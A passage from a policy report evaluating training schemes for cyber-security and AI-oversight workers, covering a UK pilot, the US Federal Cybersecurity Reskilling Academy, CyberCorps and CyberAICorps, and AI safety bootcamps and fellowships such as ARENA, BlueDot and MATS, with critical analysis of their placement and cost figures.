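| Youth Fed | Young people wanting work experience | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| Immersive Labs | Neurodiverse people, online | 193 | Not applicable | 0 |
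| National Autistic Society | Autistic people seeking apprenticeships | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PGI | Women changing career | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the pilot placed 44 of 478 participants, or 9%. That is an unfair measure of the pilot, because Youth Fed's teenagers and young adults were not expected to start work soon, and Immersive Labs' users had spent an average of about ten hours each on its exercises. A department could just as honestly publish the rate for the three projects that placed anyone, which was 44 of 92 participants, or 48%.

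A bigger problem is that some of the 44 were in internships or work placements, and RSM could not say how many. The Integrate Agency planned its training as four-day courses towards CISSP, which normally requires five years of security work, so it would be surprising if 12 of its 25 students had gone straight into ordinary security jobs. RSM advised DCMS to define the kind of employment it wanted.

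#### The comparison with unsuccessful applicants

Like the evaluators of England's Skills Bootcamps, RSM surveyed people who had applied but not taken part, and asked what they had done next. It also asked participants what they thought they would have done if turned down.

| Answer | Participants, imagining rejection (51) | Unsuccessful applicants (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Another cyber-security course | 37% | 20% |
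| A cyber-security job without more study | 2% | 5% |
| A job in another field | 20% | 45% |
| Don't know | 31% | 0% |

Of the 14 participants who had answered the survey and finished their training, five (36%) had found a security job, compared with one (6%) of the 18 unsuccessful applicants who said whether they currently worked in cyber security. With so few people, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time even if the training had no effect.

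RSM estimated that 39% of participants would have gone into cyber-security training or work without the pilot, based on their own accounts, or 25%, based on the unsuccessful applicants. It concluded that 60% to 75% of the pilot's results would not have happened without it. Applied to the 44 placements, that gave 26 to 33 extra people in work. RSM warned that the figures were only indicative, but they are less reliable than that warning implied.

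The calculation treats everyone who answered "don't know" as someone who would have left the field. If those people had split like the rest, 57% would have carried on in cyber security, and the number of extra placements falls to about 19. The calculation also treats taking another course as equivalent to getting a job. If only 6% of people in the three projects would have found security work by themselves, as among the unsuccessful applicants, about 39 of the 44 placements were extra. The data are consistent with anywhere from 19 to 39 extra placements.

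It is also unclear how well the unsuccessful applicants who answered the survey represent the rest. RSM reported a response rate of 59%, based on a total of 34 unsuccessful applicants, which it calculated by subtracting 285 participants from 319 applicants across four projects. But two of those projects had more participants than recorded applicants, and this offset most of the unsuccessful applicants to the other two. CompTIA and the Integrate Agency alone had 106 applicants who did not take part, so the response rate was at most 19%. The survey also left out all 360 people who had applied to PGI, whose course had not started.

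Providers also did not choose participants at random. One provider found that about half of its participants already had experience or qualifications in software development. If providers favoured such people, some of the gap in jobs comes from selection rather than training. Most participants who responded were still training, however, which makes the gap smaller.

Participants were nearly twice as likely to say they would otherwise have taken another course as unsuccessful applicants were to have actually taken one. Trainees may overestimate their own persistence, in which case asking them what they would have done without the course exaggerates deadweight.

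### The Federal Cybersecurity Reskilling Academy

The US government's CIO Council, which brings together the chief information officers of federal agencies, set up an academy to retrain federal employees who did not work in IT. More than 1,500 of them applied for 25 places. Agencies were asking for graduates before the course began, according to PubK Group, a news service on government contracts.

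Federal News Network's *After successful first cohort, CIO Council looking to expand* gives the final class size as 30, from 11 agencies, though GovCIO Media's *First Cybersecurity Reskilling Cohort Graduates* counts 25 graduates. Over three months in 2019, SANS taught them networking and some programming and had them practise responding to attacks. Most passed both exams, one for the Security Essentials certificate that Upskill in Cyber later used and the other for a more specialised certificate in handling incidents. Suzette Kent, then the federal chief information officer, said the pass rate was among the highest SANS had seen.

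The training led to almost no job changes. "At the end, could they get hired? No," Dorothy Aronson, who helped lead the Council's work on the workforce, told Federal Times. Her colleague Jason Gray said that two employees were going through background checks for related jobs and one was on a detail, a temporary loan to another post. In January 2020, Government Executive's *Merit Board Offers Advice to Fix Reskilling Program* reported that nobody had switched jobs.

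#### Why graduates stayed where they were

Most white-collar federal employees work under the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Each job's grade depends on its duties and the qualifications it requires. *Issues of Merit* (2020), a newsletter from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which studies the civil service, traces this to a 1949 law on equal pay for substantially equal work. Employees who change jobs move to the new job's grade.

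The academy's students already had good jobs, between grades 12 and 15 at the top of the scale, according to Nextgov's *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills*. The course prepared them to be cyber defence analysts, who are usually on lower grades. Senior security posts usually require at least a year of relevant experience at nearly the same level, and passing an exam cannot replace that, so the graduates qualified only for entry-level posts.

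A contracts specialist who earns $100,000 might find that the best analyst job open to her after the course pays $70,000, a 30% cut, because she is a beginner in the new field. The government can protect the pay of people it moves to a lower grade when it is cutting posts, but not the pay of people who choose to move. Mary Gabriel, a graduate who worked on purchasing for the Coast Guard, said she had looked for a way into an analyst's job at her grade and not found one.

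Gray also blamed time-in-grade, a rule that generally required employees to spend 52 weeks at specified lower grades before a promotion. *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, explains the rule as a guard against excessively rapid promotion. For people near the top of the scale, time-in-grade was probably a smaller obstacle than the demand for relevant experience, since time in a higher grade generally counts towards that experience. It would have been a bigger obstacle for a junior clerk hoping to jump several grades on the strength of a certificate.

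OPM proposed abolishing the time-in-grade promotion rule in the 1990s and again in 2008, when it issued a final rule but withdrew it before it took effect. It published another final rule in October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The change should help quick learners rise, but it does not give anyone the experience a senior security job requires. Tarquinii (2026), a former federal personnel chief, makes a similar point in *OPM is ending a promotion rule*, arguing that managers need to watch who gets the assignments that make people competitive.

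#### What officials concluded

James Read, the Board's director of policy, argued that the General Schedule was not designed to let mid-career staff move voluntarily into a new field on the same pay after basic training. He said the administration would have to deal with this barrier if it wanted retraining to achieve its potential, but he did not claim that would be easy. The alternative is to attach rank to the person rather than the job, as the armed forces and the Foreign Service partly do. A soldier who changes role normally keeps her rank and pay, but her superiors have more power to decide where she works.

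Another official, Bill Hunt of the Small Business Administration, thought the pay system was partly justified. FedScoop's *‘Rigid’ pay system blamed for Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy struggles* quotes him as saying that nobody could learn cyber security in six weeks. The course lasted twelve weeks, but Hunt was right that its graduates were beginners, and their pay grades reflected that. An agency that paid a new analyst $100,000 because she had been a good contracts specialist would annoy its experienced analysts.

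The two arguments are compatible. The academy taught people well but chose the wrong people for the jobs on offer. With 1,500 applicants, the organisers could have looked for employees on lower grades, for whom an analyst's post would have meant a pay rise. Or they could have asked agencies to create posts that combined graduates' previous expertise with their new skills, such as buying secure software. Kent said officials were considering temporary assignments to security posts, and giving graduates' results more weight relative to years of experience.

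#### The second class

Another contractor, Comtech, ran the second class, which finished on 20 September 2019. The CIO Council opened it to all federal employees, including those in IT, and Kent described the students as IT professionals. FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy's second cohort moves on, trainers reflect* reports that Comtech picked 20 of 600 applicants using questions about aptitude, attitude and career interests.

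Comtech tested students in a simulated network before and after the course, without multiple-choice questions. Students might have to work out how and when someone had broken in, and with what file. Of the 19 students who finished, 16 ended in a higher score band than they started in. This is much stronger evidence of practical skill than students' ratings of themselves, although the company that marked the tests had also taught the course.

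Four graduates, about 20%, had since been selected for security posts. The course may have helped, or the students may have been easier to hire because they already had IT experience. Four people are too few to tell, and the figure comes from the contractor.

### Matching the student to the vacancy

The pay problem also exists outside the US civil service. Some Upskill in Cyber students with established careers were unwilling to take a lower-paid entry-level job, so they planned more training, hoping to start higher up. People with ten years in another field are often the strongest students on a course and have the most to lose by starting again. Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics recommended extra help for career changers and for employers that were unsure how to create junior roles.

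Even people with the right experience cannot always get a post. In 2022 Congress created a scheme that let federal cyber-security staff spend 6 to 12 months at another agency. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that 634 people had applied and agencies had advertised at least 106 posts, but only eight employees had been approved. Many applicants were ineligible, some because they were contractors, and managers were reluctant to release their staff. OPM advertised no posts in 2025 and has in effect halted the scheme. Hiring freezes can also shut out qualified people, as happened to graduates of a federal scholarship in 2025.

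The mismatch would probably be a bigger problem in AI oversight, which has so few beginners' posts that a security engineer who retrains might find none, even on lower pay. Formal rules should matter less at an employer such as Britain's AI Security Institute, judging by its advert for a programme manager, but the employer still has to decide what to pay a senior engineer who is new to testing AI models. It would make sense to agree the post and the salary with an employer first, then choose students who would accept them. The US Army did roughly this with its AI technicians, who had jobs waiting.

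The academy also had benefits that a placement rate doesn't measure. Gabriel went back to the Coast Guard able to ask better questions about the security of what it was buying. Shannon Riley, who worked on privacy at the Department of Education, said she now understood what the security team could investigate after a data breach and used that knowledge weekly. An Upskill in Cyber student reported finally being able to follow meetings with the National Cyber Security Centre. A regulator that has to read AI audits could train its existing staff in the same way, without having to fill a vacancy or negotiate a pay cut. A version of the planted-fault test, using an audit report instead of an AI system, would show whether the training had worked.

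## CyberCorps: a degree in return for government service

The Reskilling Academy trained people who were too senior for the jobs on offer. CyberCorps, an American scholarship scheme, avoids that problem by recruiting university students, who expect to start in junior posts. Before their training begins, the students promise to work for the government after they graduate. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the scheme with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Department of Homeland Security. For two decades most graduates found government work. In 2025 the government cut back its hiring, and students who had kept their side of the agreement faced six-figure debts.

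### The terms

NSF gives grants to universities, which select the scholars. A scholarship covers tuition and pays a living stipend for up to three years of full-time study, usually towards a bachelor's or master's degree related to cyber security. Scholars do an internship, then work in an approved security job for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. According to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), they must start within 18 months of graduating and finish within five years. At least 70% are supposed to go to federal executive agencies. The others can work for Congress, a state, local or tribal government, or a federally funded research centre, or they can teach security at a participating university.

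Scholars who don't complete the degree or the service have to repay the money. If they can't, the scholarship becomes a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. NSF can extend the deadline, and can cancel the debt for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship.

In return, graduates get an easier way into government. Federal agencies normally have to advertise a job and compare the applicants, but the law lets them appoint a CyberCorps graduate directly and later make the job permanent, again without competition. Agencies also meet scholars at closed job fairs and try them out as interns. The internships give agencies time to process security clearances before the scholars graduate.

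The law allows agencies to hire scholars but doesn't require it, so students sign a contract to work for the government without a guaranteed job.

### The record up to October 2025

Between 2001 and October 2025, 6,146 students enrolled in CyberCorps and 5,341 graduated. Since 2018, about 55% of graduates have earned master's degrees. The Department of War (formerly Defense) has hired 1,970 scholars, or 42% of all placements, including 846 at the National Security Agency. Graduates from 2020 to 2025 earned an average of $84,587.

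Of the 2,979 scholars who found their first job between 2015 and October 2025, 81.5% started within six months of graduating, and only 3% took more than 18 months. These figures leave out anyone who never found a job.

NSF reports that 72% of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above other graduates in similar jobs. It does not say how many supervisors answered, and managers who chose to hire a scholar may be biased in the scholar's favor. A more specific sign of quality is that only 14% of graduates who had recently completed their service said their employer had sent them for training in basic skills their degree had not covered.

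The figures on how long graduates stay are harder to interpret. NSF surveyed 440 people who had finished their required service between one and eight years earlier. About 26% had spent less than two years in their first post, and 52% had spent at least three. The survey counted a move to another job with the same employer as leaving, so graduates probably stay in government longer than this, but people who left government may have been less likely to reply. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce*, a 2022 audit, had already concluded that NSF and OPM needed to address retention.

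### What the placement rate leaves out

NSF's headline figure is a placement rate of 95.3%, which is 4,724 of 4,959 graduates. The calculation leaves out another 410 graduates who were still looking for work and had not reached the 18-month deadline. Including them, or people who left without a degree, lowers the rate:

| Who is included | People | Share placed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, except the 410 still looking | 4,959 | 95% |
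| All graduates | 5,369 | 88% |
| Everyone who has left, with or without a degree | 5,525 | 86% |

(The table uses NSF's detailed placement records, which contain 28 more graduates than its summary.) The 88% is too low as a forecast, because many of the 410 should eventually find jobs. But leaving them out makes the headline rate slow to reflect a collapse in hiring. NSF's *2023 SFS Biennial Report* listed 258 graduates still looking for work in October 2023, and two years later there were 411. Over the same period, the published placement rate rose from 94% to 95.3%. Extending the deadline would presumably keep unplaced graduates out of the calculation even longer.

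The yearly placement table doesn't show how recent classes have done, because the rows for students who enrolled between 2001 and 2023 mostly repeat the figures from the 2023 edition. All the yearly rows add up to 4,056 placements, but the row of totals gives 4,724. For students who enrolled in 2022, the table lists 31 in jobs and 320 still at university in October 2025, although no scholarship lasts more than three years.

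But some scholars were having trouble finding qualifying jobs well before the hiring freeze. According to the older edition, 88 of the 359 graduates who had enrolled in 2020 were still looking for one in October 2023, and 41 of those had apparently already passed the deadline.

Even an accurate placement rate would not show how many people CyberCorps adds to government. Some scholars told the news site CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work in government, so the scheme may only have paid for their degrees. Others said they had never considered it and mainly wanted help paying for their education, so the scheme may have changed their careers. As with the Valencia course, the strongest applicants whom the universities turned down would make a useful comparison group.

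### What a graduate costs

NSF spent about $63 million on CyberCorps universities in the 2024 financial year and $72 million in 2025. Those two years ran from October 2023 to September 2025, almost exactly the period between the two sets of placement records. About 839 more students graduated in that period, so NSF spent roughly $161,000 per graduate.

This is a rough estimate, because some of the money supported students who will graduate later, and earlier budgets paid for part of these graduates' studies. It also leaves out what OPM and the employers spent. But the current scholarship rates suggest a similar figure. Each year, a graduate student gets a $37,000 stipend and $6,000 for books, travel and training, and the university can claim up to $12,000 for other costs. Over two years that comes to up to $110,000 before tuition, and tuition of $25,000 a year would bring the total to $160,000.

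A student with a two-year scholarship owes two years of service. The scholarship therefore adds about $80,000 to the government's cost for each guaranteed year of work, nearly as much as the average graduate's salary. If the graduate stays for six years, the added cost falls to about $27,000 a year. The scheme's value for money depends heavily on retention, which NSF measures poorly.

### When the government stopped hiring

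Employers' interest was already weakening at the job fair in January 2025. It drew 946 scholars, 111 more than a year earlier, but only 338 agency representatives, down from 426. Then the Trump administration froze hiring and began cutting the federal workforce.

Agencies withdrew job and internship offers, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. In July, officials emailed students telling them to "get creative" in their search. At a job fair in September, some agencies had no vacancies, and one scholar wrote that most of the jobs on offer would not have counted as service. More than 200 students organised to push agencies and Congress for a solution. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) quotes a student at Indiana University who already owed more than $100,000 for a first degree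 and now faced another $150,000. The student no longer wanted to work for the government.

The White House also proposed cutting CyberCorps' budget by 65%. The programme stopped taking new students in autumn 2025 and started again in January 2026. As a result, NSF recorded only 64 new scholars for 2025, compared with 477 for 2024.

In November 2025, during a government shutdown, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time to find work. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reports that layoffs linked to the shutdown had made the search even harder. An OPM spokeswoman said that no scholars had been sent to repayment (CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*). She presumably meant scholars caught by the freeze, since NSF's records show 170 graduates in repayment by October 2025, up from 117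 two years earlier. One student organiser welcomed OPM's reply but said more time would do little good if agencies weren't hiring.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, then announced 100 internships and graduate posts for scholars, according to MeriTalk's *CISA opens 100 cyber roles for students through CyberCorps program*. But in April 2026 CISA cancelled its summer internships because Congress had not agreed on funding for its parent department, and some applicants lost a placement for the second year running. An OPM official was confident that nearly all eligible scholars would have a place within a couple of months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. NSF's latest full placement figures predate that statement. Without an extension, students who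 graduated in May 2025 would have reached their deadline in November 2026.

The government has since started hiring technical staff again. In September, CISA was trying to rebuild its workforce (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). By mid-November, Tech Force, a separate two-year programme, had brought about 500 engineers into federal agencies (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), more than the number of scholars who were looking for work a year earlier. It isn't clear how many of the new recruits, if any, are CyberCorps graduates.

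### CyberAICorps

In 2026 NSF renamed the scheme CyberAICorps and widened it to cover both the use of AI in cyber security and the security of AI systems themselves. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, which sets out the new rules, asks each university to choose one of two focus areas:

| Focus | Aim | Minimum courses |
|---|---|---|
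| Cyber | Security experts who can use AI in their work | Four in cyber security, two in AI |
| AI | AI professionals who can protect AI systems | Four in AI, two in cyber security |

Universities must also offer scholars mentored research and applied projects. Assuming about 45 class hours per course, which is typical in the United States, the two AI courses in the cyber focus come to about 90 hours, fewer than the Valencia programme's 150. The AI focus requires about 180 hours of AI classes and should prepare students much better for AI security engineering. Neither focus requires students to learn how to test what an advanced model can do, though a university could teach it. NSF has paid for new courses elsewhere, including one on AI alignment.

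The first awards went to 14 universities in 2026. Judging by the project titles NSF published, most will teach security staff to use AI. Only two titles, from the University of Central Florida and Vanderbilt University, mention secure AI. Titles are weak evidence of what students will learn, but the list doesn't suggest a large new supply of people who can protect advanced models.

The 14 universities might support only around 200 students, because each award is worth at most $2.5 million, enough for about 15 scholars at $161,000 each. Students who started two-year scholarships in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2028.

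Many scholars will then need more experience before they can do the most relevant jobs. NSF's sample job descriptions include a Treasury advert for an AI specialist, paying $89,508 to $197,200. Even the lowest grade requires a year of specialised experience, such as helping to design or test AI models. A scholar could gain that in a first government job, if there are junior posts that involve this work.

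*The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the academics who run the scholarships at their universities wanted more places for PhD students and measures of success other than getting every scholar into federal work. Research training is closer to what evaluators need, but only about 3.5% of recent CyberCorps graduates earned doctorates, and funding is limited to three years, which covers only part of a typical American PhD.

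### Compared with a short course

A degree with an internship gives students time to learn a field and to practise under supervision. In 2023 CyberCorps also funded a free six-week course with SANS for people with no background in cyber security. Of the 169 who enrolled after a selection stage, 76 had passed the exam for a basic certificate by that December, and others were still studying. NSF's account does not include job results. A basic certificate is a reasonable goal for six weeks, but it is far below the level at which the National Security Agency hires graduates.

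That depth is expensive. One CyberCorps graduate costs about as much as 12 places on VET TEC, which would lead to four reported technology jobs at that programme's rate. The jobs are not equivalent, and neither figure allows for people who would have found such work anyway. For AI oversight, higher pay may be a better comparison. For $160,000, an agency could pay an experienced security engineer $80,000 a year above the normal salary for two years, and she could start as soon as she had clearance. Federal pay rules make that difficult, and outbidding another employer adds nobody to the field. But if the shortage is of experienced people, agencies that need evaluators soon should try to change those rules before they wait for students to graduate.

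Scholarships are slow, but the delay matters less for general skills such as statistics, programming and network security, which should stay useful longer than knowledge of any particular model. A government could fund degrees that teach these skills and add a short course on AI testing just before graduates start work.

The biggest disadvantage is that graduates depend on one employer. When technology companies cut jobs, a bootcamp graduate can apply to a hospital, a bank or a government agency. A CyberCorps graduate who takes a private job when the government stops hiring may have to repay the whole scholarship. For a student who sees a 5% chance of ending up with a $150,000 debt, the repayment requirement has an expected cost of $7,500. At 30% the cost is $45,000, more than a year's stipend, and cautious students would want even more than that in compensation. The 2025 hiring freeze gave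 students reason to consider this risk, so it may have made good students more expensive to recruit for years to come.

A similar scheme for AI oversight could share the risk more fairly by automatically suspending the repayment deadline whenever the government freezes hiring, and by letting scholars work for a wider range of employers. CyberAICorps requires work for a government organisation, so a job with an independent auditor such as METR would probably not count, even though the auditor might be doing work the public needs. Better still, a testing institute could commit to a number of posts before a university awards the scholarships, as some of the students suggested. That should be easier for AI evaluation, which has only a few dozen posts to fill, than for the whole federal security workforce.

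## AI safety bootcamps and research fellowships

Private donors already pay for much of the training a government might want to buy for AI oversight. The best-known programmes are ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London; BlueDot Impact, which mostly runs short online courses; and MATS, a fellowship whose members spend months on research under a mentor. Almost no other organisers of training for this work publish what happened to their students.

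### Who pays

Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which also paid for the evaluation course in Valencia. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of donors, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million in 2025, more than six times as much as the next largest donor, and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Only part of that goes to training. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Coefficient, lists $25.6 million for BlueDot over three years. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and helps start new organisations, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Coefficient also funds ARENA and MATS.

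AI companies contribute a little. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists free access to OpenAI's products, worth an estimated $120,000, in March 2026. The sum is small for MATS, but some of its fellows may later have to examine OpenAI's models.

### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA held its eighth round, ARENA 8.0, in May and June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several AI safety groups share. The optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. Students then spent a week each on how language models work inside, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and evaluating language models, then a final week on a project of their own. In the evaluation week they worked out what harm a model might do, wrote tests for it and built AI agents, using the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

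ARENA chose 35 people from 571 applicants after a coding test and interviews. Eight could not come, so 27 started, and 26 finished. Twelve of the finishers held doctorates or were working towards one, and eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. The 96% completion rate is far higher than at the large public bootcamps, but those courses were less selective. ARENA rejected about 20 applicants for every person who started.

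ARENA had run a course with the same timetable in January and February, before it added a good deal of new material:

| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 370 | 571 |
| Finished | 29 | 26 |
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
| Self-rated skill in evaluating language models, before and after | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Self-rated confidence in designing an evaluation, before and after | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |
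| Average guess at the time needed to learn the material alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
| Had a full-time AI safety job lined up | 0 | 6 |
| Were being considered for one | 4 | 6 |

#### What self-ratings measure

Students rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). On average, those in the later round rated themselves 3.6 points higher on evaluation after five weeks, one of which was spent on the subject. They probably learned a lot, but the ratings are a poor measure of how much.

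The later group came from a larger pool of applicants and had more academic experience, yet rated itself lower at both the start and the end. ARENA thinks that doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. If so, the ratings reflect modesty as well as skill and can't be used to compare groups. Comparing the same students' ratings before and after the course is safer, but a beginner who has never designed an evaluation can't know what a 10 would look like. ARENA asked students afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. In the January group, similar numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right, while most of the later group thought they had been about right.

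The students' comments are more informative. Some wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Students also said the evaluation exercises gave them less feedback on whether their work was on track than earlier weeks' exercises had. So their confidence rose by more than half the distance to a perfect score in the week when they had the least evidence of how well they were doing.

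A short practical exam at the start and end, such as the planted-fault test, would settle much of this. ARENA could also send the exam to the people it selected who couldn't attend, nine in the earlier round and eight in the later one. They passed the same selection, so they would make a small, inexpensive comparison group, as long as most of them missed the program for reasons unrelated to ability.

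#### The time saved

The guess of 9.6 weeks is the sum of four separate guesses:

| Topic (one week each at ARENA) | Average guess at time to learn it alone |
|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 2.6 weeks |
| How language models work inside | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluating language models | 1.3 weeks |

By the students' estimates, ARENA saved them more than five weeks in total but only about a day and a half on evaluation, the topic that matters most for oversight. ARENA accepts that students could have learned much of the evaluation material on their own. Only one of the 26 students chose evaluation as their favourite part of the course.

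These guesses assume that people would have studied alone without the course. One student wrote that the main benefit was the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen", and another doubted they would have learned a tenth of the material alone. For students like them, the course did more than save time. Others, especially those already working in the field, might have learned what they needed on the job.

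#### The jobs

All six people with jobs lined up had their offers before the course began, so it cannot have taught them the skills that won them the jobs, though it may help them do the work better. Six other students were in hiring processes when the course ended. ARENA credits two of these processes to the students' weeks in the London office and calls them "counterfactual placements", although neither student had an offer yet. It credited one in the earlier round. A provider could truthfully advertise that 12 of 26 students (46%) had jobs or were being considered for one, but ARENA traces the prospects of only two (8%) to the course.

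The figures date from the last day of the course, when eight more students were applying for jobs. A follow-up after a year or two would be much more useful.

### BlueDot's students of 2022

BlueDot has published a longer follow-up. In 2022 the team behind BlueDot ran an introductory course on AI alignment, mostly reading and group discussion. The team received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent £440 a student. In 2024 BlueDot looked up those 342 people on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and surveyed them about what they had done since. It found 123 (36%) working about full time on AI safety, compared with 18 (5%) when they were accepted. The percentages are of everyone offered a place, because BlueDot did not reliably record who attended.

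To estimate how many of the 105 newcomers owed their careers to the course, BlueDot checked their application forms. Eighty-five had already said they wanted to work on AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. BlueDot claims only to have helped this group find good jobs sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. From their survey answers, BlueDot concluded that they would not be in the field without the course.

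This method is more careful than counting every graduate with a job, and it cuts the claimed effect by four-fifths. If the figure of 20 is right, the course cost about £7,500 for each person it added, though other programmes, universities and employers must have paid for much of those people's later training.

The true number could be higher or lower. Some of the 20 would probably have changed direction anyway, because anyone who applies to a course on AI alignment is already interested, whatever career they name on the form, and ChatGPT came out later that year and drew many people towards AI. But some of the 85 had only vague plans and might never have acted on them. BlueDot could have narrowed the range by checking how many of the 108 applicants it did not offer places to were working on AI safety by 2024. They were presumably weaker on average, but the course would have deserved much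 less credit if a fifth of them were than if hardly any were.

BlueDot Impact now has more than 10,000 alumni of courses that last 25 to 40 hours, and advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot does not define such a role or explain how it calculated the figure. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, which is roughly the whole field. Two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well, according to an October 2026 interview that BlueDot published with its own Dewi Erwan. So either "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety or the 25% describes only some of the graduates.

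### Months of research under a mentor

MATS is the largest of the research fellowships. Ryan Kidd, speaking for MATS, said it takes about 100 fellows twice a year and plans to take 120. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, often from an AI company or a safety organisation. According to MATS, about three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding. Its *Summer 2026* page reports that about 80% of those who apply for the extension get it. For most fellows, the training is therefore closer to an apprenticeship than to a short course.

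MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd estimated that each additional fellow costs $40,800, about a quarter of the rough cost of a CyberCorps graduate. The cost may have risen since, because MATS is offering fellows in its next winter programme a $19,200 stipend, up to $24,000 of computing, and free food and housing.

#### Where the fellows went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers. About 84 people, or 54%, did not reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the overall share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but people who have left a field often ignore surveys about it. Later figures are similar. Kidd reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked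 on AI safety, and MATS now reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". That category is much wider than evaluation and includes people who work for the companies that auditors have to examine.

About 78% of MATS alumni thought that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many chose "probably". Of the alumni who got past a first job interview, 92% gave MATS some credit, most often for improving their skills.

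Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have come to MATS without a stipend, which weakens the case for the programme's effect. Thomas-Walters argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field by another route. MATS says it cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 programme in response to similar answers.

The most striking outcomes are new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that his company, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. His account carries more weight than a questionnaire score because he knows the company's history. The founder of Timaeus, another research group, more cautiously thought that MATS had probably brought the group's research forward by more than a year. If one in several hundred fellows founds an organisation like Apollo,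 an average placement rate will badly understate the fellowship's value to oversight.

### Do mentors limit growth?

Among MATS alumni, 72% called mentoring the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. Mentors who were less helpful were mostly short of time or new to mentoring. In the online discussion of Thomas-Walters's article, Kidd wrote that mentors are unpaid volunteers who won't work with people they haven't chosen, and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.

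Even so, MATS has grown quickly. According to MATS, it had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, reached about 100 fellows a round within two years, and added an autumn round in 2026, for a total of three a year. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in 2022 but turned away nearly three-quarters of those who offered in winter 2026. So MATS has plenty of would-be mentors but a shortage of ones it considers good enough.

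Mentoring three fellows for two hours a week each over 12 weeks would take a senior evaluator only 72 hours, or about two working weeks. That time is well spent if one of the three becomes a competent evaluator who would otherwise have done something else, but wasted if all three would have become competent evaluators anyway. But the few people who could teach evaluation well are also testing new models against deadlines. MATS doesn't pay them to mentor, and a government could test whether paying their employers for the time would lead more of them to do it.

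Finding jobs for the fellows may soon be harder than finding mentors. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The field has two to three thousand people, so it would have to roughly double in a year to employ them all. Some will return to universities or take another fellowship, but the field can't have been short of that many junior researchers. Żurek's review found a shortage of senior mentors and experienced managers, much as the complaints from employers of evaluators suggest.

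### What organisers and critics dispute

Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. None had a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. One published its full cost per outcome. She objects that the programmes have not ruled out deadweight (participants would have entered the field anyway) or displacement (participants took jobs that others would have filled), so a placement may add nobody to the field.

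Only one of the 17, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research traced the careers of 101 participants instead of relying on a survey, which avoids the problem of people who don't reply. It then judged, person by person, whether those who had taken up research would have managed to do so without the camp. These judgements are still guesses, though they come from an outsider rather than the camp itself.

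The organisers have several answers. Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. He also argues that the strongest applicants would take a better offer if they had one, since MATS pays less than a job at a leading safety organisation. This shows that fellows preferred MATS to their alternatives at the time, but not how long they would otherwise have taken to find a job. Other defenders said that employers save time when a programme has already screened applicants, and that fellows meet people with whom they later start organisations. Employers could estimate the value of the screening. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has examined MATS in detail several times, but it has not published the results, so a government that wanted to copy the programme couldn't learn from them.

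An organiser from ML4Good, which runs other AI safety bootcamps, defended them by saying that the top three students in a class often achieve more than the other twelve. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from someone else, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Both may be right. A bootcamp could owe its reputation to people it barely helped, while doing the most for students in the middle of the class, whose later careers attract little attention.

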